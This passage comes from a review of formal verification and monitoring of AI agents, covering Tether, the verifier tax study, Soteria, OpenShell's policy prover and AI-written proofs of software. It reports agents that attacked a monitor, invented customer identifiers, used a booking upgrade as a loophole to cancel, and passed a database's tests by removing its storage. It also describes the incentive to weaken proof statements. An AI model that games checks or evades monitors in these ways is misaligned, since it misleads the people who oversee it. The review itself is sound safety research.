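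These theorems are about abstract actions, so they apply to the real computer only if Tether translates system calls correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation but did not prove it correct. They generated file operations for which they knew the right answer and checked Tether's answers against it. They also had a hostile language-model agent attack the monitor, and fixed the faults this exposed until the agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero. The guarantee also assumes that the operating system and the program that records system calls work correctly.

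For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two programming and system administration benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | False alarms, out of 1,590 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
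| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The language model, given the same policy in writing, raised fewer false alarms than Tether, but it applied the rules inconsistently and missed 37 attacks. Its verdict on the same run could also change when Sistla and colleagues repeated the test.

Catching all 344 attacks is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.9 per cent, by the rule of three. That bound assumes the policy had not been developed on these attacks, but Sistla and colleagues had refined it on traces from the same benchmarks. They also counted only runs in which Tether could interpret every action. They estimate that no formal monitor could judge 28.2 per cent of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent of those in LinuxArena, because the harm depends on what the content means. For example,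 an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit doesn't break any rule about who may write where.

Tether also cannot yet interpret what happens inside a database. It can detect and block a command that is about to contact one, which would have prevented the deletion at Replit but also stopped the agent from reading the data or doing most of its work on the app. Replit's read-only copy is a better solution to that problem. For PocketOS, the proved rule that limits network requests to the hosts a task declares would have blocked the deletion if the staging task had not listed Railway's servers.

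Real attacks are rare, so most of Tether's alarms would be false even though it wrongly flags only 4.7 per cent of harmless runs. If one run in a thousand is an attack, Tether would raise about 47 false alarms for each attack it stopped. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested would raise about 290 false alarms in the same thousand runs. Of the 74 false alarms that Tether raised in testing, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, and Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag these. Another 17 came from commands that search through every file, including secret ones. Tether cannot detect whether the command used what it read, so it treats everything the command read as used.

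### The verifier tax

A monitor can enforce only safety properties, and an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Because users also want the task done, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents completed tasks safely. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent must leave the company's database in the correct final state and follow rules along the way, such as checking the customer's identity before changing an order.

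For n tasks, let Rᵢ be 1 if task i ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the task. The safe success rate is

(1/n) Σ Rᵢ (1 − Vᵢ)

If an agent completes 22 of 100 tasks correctly but breaks a rule in 21 of those 22, its success rate is 22 per cent and its safe success rate is 1 per cent.

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 conversations with two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the basic version, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the other versions, the same model also planned each step and then, under a different prompt, acted as a verifier that could reject a proposed action and explain why. The agent had up to three attempts. If the verifier rejected all three, the last proposal ran anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of conversations. The table compares the basic agent with a version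 whose verifier had the company's rules in its prompt.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, with verifier | Safe success, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

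With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop domain, the verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of the actions that broke the rules, but the agent completed only 0.6 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. This safe success rate exceeded 5 per cent in only one combination of model, domain and design, where it was 5.3 per cent.

In every row of the table, safe success was at least as high with the verifier as without it. The table therefore does not support the claim that blocking unsafe actions reduces safe completions, although people often cite it as evidence for that. The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. Agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text because of the planning, checks and repeated attempts.

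One reason that frequent blocking produced little safe success is that rejecting an action does not give the agent an alternative. Sah and colleagues report that in nearly 85 per cent of interventions the agent failed to find a safe way to continue. In one successful case, the agent tried to change a booking before checking who the customer was. The verifier rejected the change, and the agent asked for a passport number or an email address and then completed the task.

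Another reason is that the agents often made up names or customer numbers. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 93.7 per cent of its conversations in the shop. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up an account under an invented name and postcode. The verifier did little about invented details, apparently because it enforced a different specification from the one used in the audit that produced the safety figures. Under its published prompt, it had to approve every search for a customer's records, whereas the audit counted invented details as a violation.

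Sah and colleagues propose replacing this part of the verifier with an ordinary program that checks where each identifier came from. In temporal logic, the rule might be

□ (call uses identifier x → ◆ x received from the customer or a tool)

which has the same form as the rule for Lemkin's database. A program could enforce it without a language model's judgement, as long as the trace records every message and result. The agent would still have to find another way to finish the task.

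The figures are also low because these agents were weak. Their overall success rate never reached 30 per cent, even without a verifier, and safe success cannot exceed overall success. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than the two they tested.

Dantas and colleagues note that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from this one study and needs independent replication. The experiments on AgentDojo, STAC and Tether do not replicate it, because they replayed recordings, in which the agent cannot react when a monitor blocks it. Tether's false alarm rate therefore measures how often it would interrupt harmless work, but not how often the agent would still finish the task.

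### Grading the evidence

Dantas and colleagues assessed the field's nine main empirical claims using GRADE, a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", meaning that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains. The review also assessed individual studies for risk of bias, which it rated low in six, moderate in 14 (including the AgentSpec and verifier tax papers) and high in 12. The other six made no empirical claim that it could rate.

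A low grade means that a figure such as 65 per cent from one set of household tasks is a poor prediction for a bank or a hospital, though monitors may still work there. The grades do not apply to theorems like those about Tether's policy, which hold for every sequence of actions if their assumptions are true. How often those assumptions are true in practice is also an empirical question.

The review is limited because a single reviewer selected the studies, although three authors later screened a repeated search independently and agreed well. The main search also ended in May 2026, before *Tether* and the study of AgentDojo and STAC appeared. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of existing monitors covered only single steps or short sequences, whereas Tether's labels follow data through any number of copies. Another approach is to check the whole plan before the agent starts,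 which depends on correctly translating people's requirements into logic.

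## Proving an agent's plan and permissions before it acts

A runtime monitor checks one action at a time, so it can allow several steps and then block the only one that would finish the task. For example, a customer-service agent might cancel a flight and only then find that the rules forbid the replacement the customer wanted. Checking the whole plan in advance can prevent this. Two systems from 2026 apply formal verification before the agent acts. Soteria, from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, verifies an agent's plan. The policy prover in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents securely, verifies changes to what an agent may access.

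### Tool contracts and policy rules

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) begins with a one-time setup for each kind of work, such as airline customer service. A language model drafts formal specifications from the airline's written policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools. People then check the drafts against the policy, clause by clause.

Each tool gets a contract with a precondition that must hold before a call and a postcondition that must hold afterwards. For a payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition might be that the tool returns a confirmation number.

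Policy rules cover sequences of calls. One airline rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the rule is

∀ cancellation c, ∃ check k: (k comes before c) ∧ (k and c concern the same reservation) ∧ (k returned "true")

where "true" means that no flight on the reservation has been flown. Another rule requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of that reservation, so the agent cannot make up a figure. The airline's policy took 24 such rules and a few hours' work.

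### From a request to a verified plan

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking. A language model acting as planner writes a plan, which is a flowchart of tool calls with conditions on its branches:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Compute the number of hours since booking.
3. If the number is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. If it is more than 24, refuse.

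Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, a program verifier that uses an SMT solver, and checks three properties on every path through it.

- Contracts. At each call, the verifier works out what must be true by then, using the branches taken so far and the postconditions of earlier calls. It then proves that the call's precondition follows.
- Progress. The agent must never get stuck. If step 3 had covered only "less than 24" and "more than 24", the agent would have no next step exactly 24 hours after booking, and the verifier would reject the plan.
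- Policy. The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path, with their order, inputs and results. On the path that cancels the reservation, the log contains a cancellation but no earlier check for flown flights, so the plan breaks the rule.

The planner receives a message that identifies the broken rule, and it revises the plan. The new plan must both run the check before the cancellation and refuse the cancellation if the check returns "false". The planner can retry eight times. If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the one it could prove the most about and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove.

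Longer plans are harder to get right, so the planner builds them from sub-plans that Soteria has already verified. A cancellation sub-plan, for example, has its own contract requiring that, given a valid reservation, it either cancels the reservation or leaves it unchanged. The verifier can then treat the sub-plan as a single tool call. In an experiment with the language model GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans built this way passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 plans without sub-plans.

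### Carrying out the plan

The agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps, which Soteria shortens as results arrive. The agent may still choose other steps, so a runtime monitor checks every call against the contracts and rules. If the agent tries to cancel before completing the required check, the monitor blocks the call and gives the reason, and the agent can find the missing step in its plan. Sah and colleagues had found that agents usually failed to find a safe way to continue after a verifier rejected an action.

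If a tool's result violates its postcondition, Soteria stops the task, because the proof assumed the postcondition would hold. A stricter mode permits only the calls that come next in the plan. This would also block harmless extra calls, such as looking up a second reservation the customer asked about.

### What the benchmarks found

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, supplied 50 airline tasks and 114 online shop tasks. The other 43 came from Toolathlon and involved files, documents and the command line. They compared Soteria with four alternatives: an agent with only the written policy, a language model that judged each call (NeMo Guardrails), and two monitors that checked formal rules at run time (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly without breaking a rule, for Soteria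 and for the best of the four alternatives in each case.

| Language model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Shop: best alternative | Shop: Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
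| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

Agents using Soteria broke no rules, whereas every alternative allowed some violations. But Soteria's monitor blocks any call that would violate a safety rule, and He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules, so the perfect score on those rules follows from the design.

The success rates are more informative, but the proofs may not explain much of the improvement. In the shop, Claude Opus 4.6 without Soteria often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected kind of change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one, whereas with Soteria it did so in all of them. An unverified plan might also have given it the next step.

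He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time in the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

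Verification alone made little difference, partly because the agent could depart from a verified plan. The monitor made the largest difference. No version combined the monitor with an unverified plan, so the experiment does not show how much the proofs add to the monitor.

Soteria can also make an agent complete fewer tasks and cost more to run. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 with only the written policy completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without a violation. With Soteria it completed eight, all without a violation. In the airline tasks, Soteria raised the same model's cost per task from $0.32 to $0.80, because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 per task.

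The main figures come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three retries for planning. In those runs, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec's was 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Checking changes to permissions

A plan covers one task, but an agent that runs for weeks will sometimes need access that nobody foresaw. OpenShell confines each agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request against a policy. The policy can, for instance, allow an agent to read from a service but not write to it.

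When the supervisor blocks a request, the agent can propose a change to the policy. In a demonstration by the OpenShell developer zredlined (2026), a coding agent that could not write a file to GitHub drafted a narrow new rule, a developer approved it, and the agent finished the job. The process took about two minutes. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that this kind of review fails at the scale on which agents work. The policy prover gives the reviewer either a proof that the permissions stay within the boundary the operator set or a specific action that exceeds it.

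Watson cites earlier work at Amazon Web Services on policies for three of its services: EC2, which rents out computers; S3, which stores files; and IAM, which controls who may do what. A large customer may have many overlapping rules, some granting access and others denying it, and a misplaced wildcard can make private files public. Amazon's tool Zelkova, which John Backes and colleagues described in 2018, translates such policies into logic and uses SMT solvers to compare them. A customer can then check whether any request from outside the company could read its files, without trying requests one by one.

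### A search for one bad request

To compare two network policies, treat a request r as a list of values. The OpenShell project's design notes from June 2026 include the program that makes the request, the host it contacts, the port, the method (such as GET for reading) and the path. Let Old(r) be true if the old policy allows r, and New(r) if the new one does. The question "does the new policy allow anything the old one forbade?" then becomes a search for an r that satisfies

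New(r) ∧ ¬Old(r)

where ¬ means "not". An SMT solver either finds such a request, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

Suppose the old policy allows GET requests on port 443 to two hosts, api.example.com and docs.example.com. It forbids a request if (1) its port is not 443, (2) its method is not GET, or (3) its host is neither of those two.

The first proposed rule allows GET requests on port 443 to any host whose name ends in "example.com". Its author wanted to cover the company's own sites with one short rule. The solver looks for a request that this rule allows and the old policy forbids. Cases 1 and 2 are impossible, because the new rule also requires port 443 and GET. In case 3, the host must end in "example.com" without being either of the two named hosts. The solver might return this request:

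- host: badexample.com
- port: 443
- method: GET

Anyone could register badexample.com, and the agent could then send company data there in the address it requests. The rule's author had forgotten the dot before "example.com". Adding the dot would exclude badexample.com, but the solver would still find other hosts, such as test.example.com, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the agent should reach them.

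The second proposed rule allows GET requests on port 443 to docs.example.com, provided the path begins with "/manual/". Cases 1 and 2 are impossible as before. Case 3 is also impossible, because docs.example.com is one of the two permitted hosts. There are no other cases, so the new rule allows nothing that the old policy forbade, whatever the length of the path.

Solvers label these outcomes SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable). ShoreGuard, a third-party tool with a similar check, shows either the counterexample in a table or a message that the property holds.

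Searching in both directions shows whether two rules are equivalent. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) uses this to check an agent's rewrite of a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production:

(production ∧ port = 80) ∨ (production ∧ port = 443)

Here ∨ means "or". Suppose the agent shortens the rule to

production ∧ port = 80 ∨ port = 443

Because ∧ takes precedence over ∨, the short version allows port 443 everywhere. The solver would return a request on port 443 outside production. With brackets around "port = 80 ∨ port = 443", the two versions are equivalent.

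### Boundaries, narrow rules and chains of programs

A useful new permission always allows something that the old policy forbade, so comparing it with the old policy alone would flag every useful change. The OpenShell notes therefore propose comparing it with the maximum access the operator is willing to grant. They also warn that a rule within this limit can still be too broad, for example if it opens every path on a server when the supervisor had blocked a single request. The solver could also detect this, by searching for a newly allowed request other than the blocked one. The notes describe this work as a feasibility study that does not yet approve changes automatically.

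Permissions can also combine to allow actions that a policy was meant to prevent. OpenShell's first prover, from March 2026, looked for ways an agent could send data out or write despite a read-only policy. For example, an agent that is not allowed to contact a server itself may be allowed to start a program that can.

Some policy languages are so expressive that no algorithm can compare every pair of policies. In Cedar, a language developed at Amazon, the comparison is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always do it. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this as one reason for adopting Cedar.

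The prover determines which requests a policy allows, but not what the receiving service does with them. If the policy lets an agent send commands to a hosting company, a single permitted command might still delete a database, as happened at PocketOS.

### Turning plain language into logic

Both systems depend on a formal statement of what people want. Dantas and colleagues call writing this statement the bottleneck, because only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations from plain language were correct on one benchmark. That benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), tests how well language models translate descriptions of puzzles into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A program checks whether each translation is equivalent to a known correct one, since the same puzzle can be written correctly in many ways.

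The lower figure is for GPT-4o without extra training, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B after training on examples from the benchmark. A planner could solve 94.4 per cent of GPT-4o's translations, so about 70 per cent of them were solvable but wrong. A plan that solved one of these would look like a success.

These figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would mistranslate a safety rule. The puzzles involved stacking blocks, carrying balls and painting tiles, and both models are more than two years old. Many errors were also technical. The models often added object categories that the puzzle's definition did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

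Soteria provides newer evidence but no error rate. Language models helped draft its rules in 2026 and people checked them, but while auditing their results, He and colleagues still found rules they had encoded wrongly and others that were missing.

### A valid proof of the wrong rule

He and colleagues summarise the airline's rule about flown flights as "Check flown status before cancelling." Read literally, the sentence requires a check but not any particular result. A translator could easily write

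∀ cancellation c, ∃ check k: (k comes before c) ∧ (k and c concern the same reservation)

and leave out the condition that k returned "true". Suppose the planner then produces this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Check whether the passenger has flown any part of it.
3. Cancel the reservation.

The verifier proves that every path through the plan satisfies the rule. A passenger who has already flown from London to New York asks to cancel the return ticket. The check returns "false", but the agent cancels the whole reservation anyway, so the passenger may get a refund for a flight already taken. The proof is still valid, and the monitor raises no alarm because it enforces the same rule.

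One safeguard is to translate the rule twice, independently, and have a solver search for a case in which the two versions disagree. Here the solver would find a cancellation made after a check that returned "false". The airline's staff could then decide, without reading any logic, whether to allow that cancellation. The method fails if both translators make the same mistake.

Even an accurate translation can leave a loophole. The airline lets passengers cancel business-class reservations. In one test without Soteria, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their formula for this part of the policy requires only that an earlier lookup showed a business-class cabin or that another ground for cancelling applied. An agent could therefore satisfy the formula by upgrading the reservation,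 looking it up again and then cancelling it, unless another rule prevented the upgrade.

### When the world changes after approval

Verifying a plan in advance covers steps the agent has not yet taken, including steps it must not omit. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because it is a liveness property. Soteria can prove that every successful path through the plan includes the reading step, then checks at the end of the task that the agent has read the file. Advance verification can also expose a dead end before the agent takes a step it cannot undo.

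The verifier has no access to the tools' actual results, however, so it relies on their contracts. The monitor checks the actual results but cannot check future steps. The two checks therefore complement each other, but some changes in the environment can get past both.

Suppose the agent checks a reservation at 10:00, finds that the passenger has not flown, and asks the customer to confirm the cancellation. The flight leaves at 10:30 with the passenger on board, and the customer confirms at 10:40. The 10:00 check returned "true", which is all the rule requires, so both the proof and the monitor allow the cancellation. NASA's Remote Agent stopped because of a similar gap, in which an event occurred after a thread had checked for it but before the thread went to sleep.

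A time limit on the check would make the gap smaller. The airline could close it by having the cancellation tool check and cancel in one indivisible step, like a critical section. The agent's plan would then no longer have to guarantee this rule.

Soteria reduces the problem in conversations by replanning after each reply. If a tool's behavior changes, for example because its supplier has updated it, the monitor can detect this only after a call, and only if the result violates the postcondition. Stopping at that point may leave the work half done, with a reservation cancelled but no refund paid.

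Permissions last longer than plans, so more can change while they are in force. A proof that a policy stays within its boundary remains valid until someone edits the policy or the boundary, even if the services it covers change. A permitted service might add a way to delete data at an address the agent is already allowed to use, or a permitted domain name might get a new owner. Operators can limit this risk by making permissions expire, so that someone has to review them again. Raman expects the move to Cedar to open a path towards such temporal policies, which depend on time as well as on the request.

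## Code written by AI agents and proved by them

A coding agent made a database about six times faster by removing its ability to store data, and the new version passed its tests. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, attributes the story to a talk by Ion Stoica at the AI Conference. The database was a key-value store, which stores each value under a name, called a key, and returns it on request. The values in the test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's version calculated each value instead of looking it up.

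Nobody had written down that the store must return whatever value the user put in:

> For every key k and value v, if v is the last value stored under k, a request for k returns v.

Suppose every value in the test data were twice its key. A program that ignored the stored value and returned twice the key would pass every test. A verifier would reject it and give a counterexample, such as a user who stores 7 under key 3 and gets back 6. But if the verifier's model of the environment let users store only twice the key, the verifier would accept the program, because the requirement would hold in that model. Stoica and colleagues call the missing requirement a "requirement gap" and the unrealistic test data a "model gap". These are the two weak points of any theorem about an agent, ψ and φ, and Lorica notes that fixing one would not necessarily have fixed the other.

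Coding agents can also write proofs. In late 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a large set of proofs that AI agents had written about widely used software.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem's researchers, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on a vast number of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test feeds its input to one part of a library, called an entry point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned 239 of these tests into theorems of the form

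> For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

The theorems are about compiled programs, which here are sequences of instructions for a type of processor called RISC-V. The proofs use a model of how each instruction affects the processor and its memory. For example, suppose a program reads a number n from a file and copies n bytes into a space with room for 100. The proof needs the invariant that no byte lands beyond position 100. If n can be larger than 100, the copying step breaks the invariant, and the case in which the proof fails describes the bug. If the program copies only when the file begins with a particular four-byte code, purely random inputs reach the copying step about once in 4 billion tries, but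 the proof still has to cover it.

According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof checker. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

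The model covers a program that runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built in. It leaves out interactions between threads, code loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project to extend verification to x86. The project began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a proof covering complete runs of one x86 program. The x86 code is much harder to reason about. For example, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V library and 316 in the x86 one.

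Each of Anthropic's theorems also covers only the way its fuzz test uses the library. The stream-reading library that Lim and colleagues describe had a valid proof of this form but still overran its data when a program read from it twice. A no-crash theorem doesn't rule out wrong answers, so the database that stored nothing could satisfy one too.

### Less labour, and a weaker theorem

The seL4 microkernel has about 8,700 lines of code and took about twenty person-years to verify. Anthropic's project took a few weeks. Even if all 15 listed authors had worked on nothing else for six weeks, that would be less than two person-years of labour for 239 theorems. This estimate excludes the cost of computing and of tools built earlier.

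However, some of the theorems are stronger than others. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that experts spent years on that specification. Anthropic avoided most of this work by taking its requirements from existing tests. Claude did prove one stronger property, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

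The labour needed for proof has still fallen a lot, and recently. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's coding agent was new, reports that the agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager" to guide it.

### Signal's compiled code

Google DeepMind's project proved much more than the absence of crashes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified security guarantees of the messaging app Signal in its reference software, libsignal, compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. The main guarantees are:

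- Handshake secrecy. Only the two people in a conversation learn the key that their devices agree on at the start.
- Authentication. A message that appears to come from a contact did come from that contact.
- Forward secrecy. An attacker who steals a device's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security. After such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the devices have exchanged fresh keys.

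The work had four parts:

1. An agent guided by people writes the specification in Lean, the proof checker that Tether's developers used.
2. A formal model defines the effect of each ARM instruction.
3. A team of agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it proves the approved specification, so the agents cannot make their task easier by changing the statement.

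The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in a four-week project. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. At 50 lines a page, people have about 520 pages to review instead of 130,000.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantees. The verified program is a small command-line tool that uses libsignal to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages. The proofs do not cover the rest of libsignal, including the code that generates keys. This omission is important because an attacker who can guess a badly generated key does not need to break the protocol.

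The proofs about messages also assume that the ciphers are sound and that the attacker has no quantum computer. Against a future quantum attacker, the team proved only handshake secrecy, using a symbolic proof. Such a proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, so it can expose flaws in how the protocol uses a cipher but not weaknesses in the cipher itself.

To check that the specification was strong enough to exclude known bugs, the team put two old bugs back into the code. The agents then proved that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Two bugs are a small sample, but few verification projects test their specifications this way.

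A separate project, Signal Shot, aims to verify Signal's source code, which programmers write and a compiler translates into machine instructions. It is a joint effort by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean (Lean FRO, 2026). A proof about machine code covers only one compiled version. A proof about source code can serve for every type of processor but, unlike a proof about machine code, depends on the compiler being correct.

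### Why the author of a proof need not be trustworthy

A formal proof can be hard to find but easy to check, whoever wrote it, just as factoring 8,051 takes some work but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Every step applies a fixed rule, such as concluding B from "A" and "if A, then B", and the part of the proof checker called the kernel checks each step. A language model may guess, make mistakes or even try to deceive, but a correct kernel will reject any invalid step. Users still have to trust the checker, the statement it checked, and the formal model of the machine that runs the code.

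Proof checkers can have faults, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean. Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition or, as a shortcut, by running compiled code. For a request to extract one byte of a text at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. This made it possible to prove in Lean that the same piece was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including true ones such as Fermat's Last Theorem and false ones such as 1 = 2.

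The kernel was not at fault, and users can detect when a proof relies on compiled code, because Lean lists the axioms a proof depends on and this reliance appears as an extra one. Anthropic had a team of agents write a genuine formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. Another program checked that the theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

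No library contains an agreed statement of what a messaging app or a processor should do. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) objects that people must still trust a huge amount, including models of both the processor and the operating system. Leip argues that most of this trust has to be established only once, because the same checker and processor model work for every program. That is persuasive for the processor, whose makers publish what each instruction does. It does not help with the statement of what a program should do, which is different for each program.

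### A true but useless theorem

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and requires a proof that the output is always in ascending order. The agent could return a function that ignores its input and outputs an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts the proof. The table shows what happens as the programmer adds requirements one at a time.

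| Requirement | A wrong function that meets it | Its output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Return an empty list | nothing |
| It is as long as the input | Return zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in it occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
| Each number occurs as often as in the input | None | 1, 2, 3 is the only possible output |

Even sorting, one of the simplest tasks in programming, takes some care to specify. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which language models write programs and prove them correct in Lean. They found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, each of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

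An impossible assumption can also make a theorem useless. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a language model had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. In the model's version, x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true and the false step becomes provable. An agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way.

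Testing can help to catch such mistakes. In Anthropic's project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it followed a formal description of how Python should behave. The team then ran over 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95 per cent of the programs, and the rest were known edge cases. Because the interpreter had been proved to follow the description, this agreement was evidence that the description was right.

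### Whether verification is now cheap

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest parts of verification and make it much faster, cheaper and easier for non-experts. Galois sells formal verification, but others share its optimism. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that AI has increased the need for proof because people understand less of the code that agents write for them.

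The dispute became public when Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's coding agent, posted the results of a small experiment. Claude had translated the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into formal models. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt, while others replied that nobody knew what such proofs were about.

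Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, think the sceptics are half right. They say the bugs were real, but the model was Claude's own interpretation of the code, so a proof about the model might not hold for the code. In one test, researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that etcd uses. This passed every check but had little to do with etcd itself. Such specifications, when written by leading language models, scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching the real code.

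That criticism applies much less to the Signal and 123-library proofs, which are about the actual machine instructions rather than a language model's summary of the program. The specification could still be wrong. AI has made specifications less work to write too, since an agent drafted Signal's, but people still had to decide whether it was the right one. The CLEVER audit suggests that human review misses many errors, but it also offers some hope, because the auditors used AI agents to find them.

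The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem. Proofs have become easy to produce when the requirement is simple to state, such as that a program doesn't crash, or when experts have already worked it out, as they had for secure messaging. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This is good advice, particularly for software such as user interfaces, which Keles thinks have no single notion of correctness.

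### What this changes for agents

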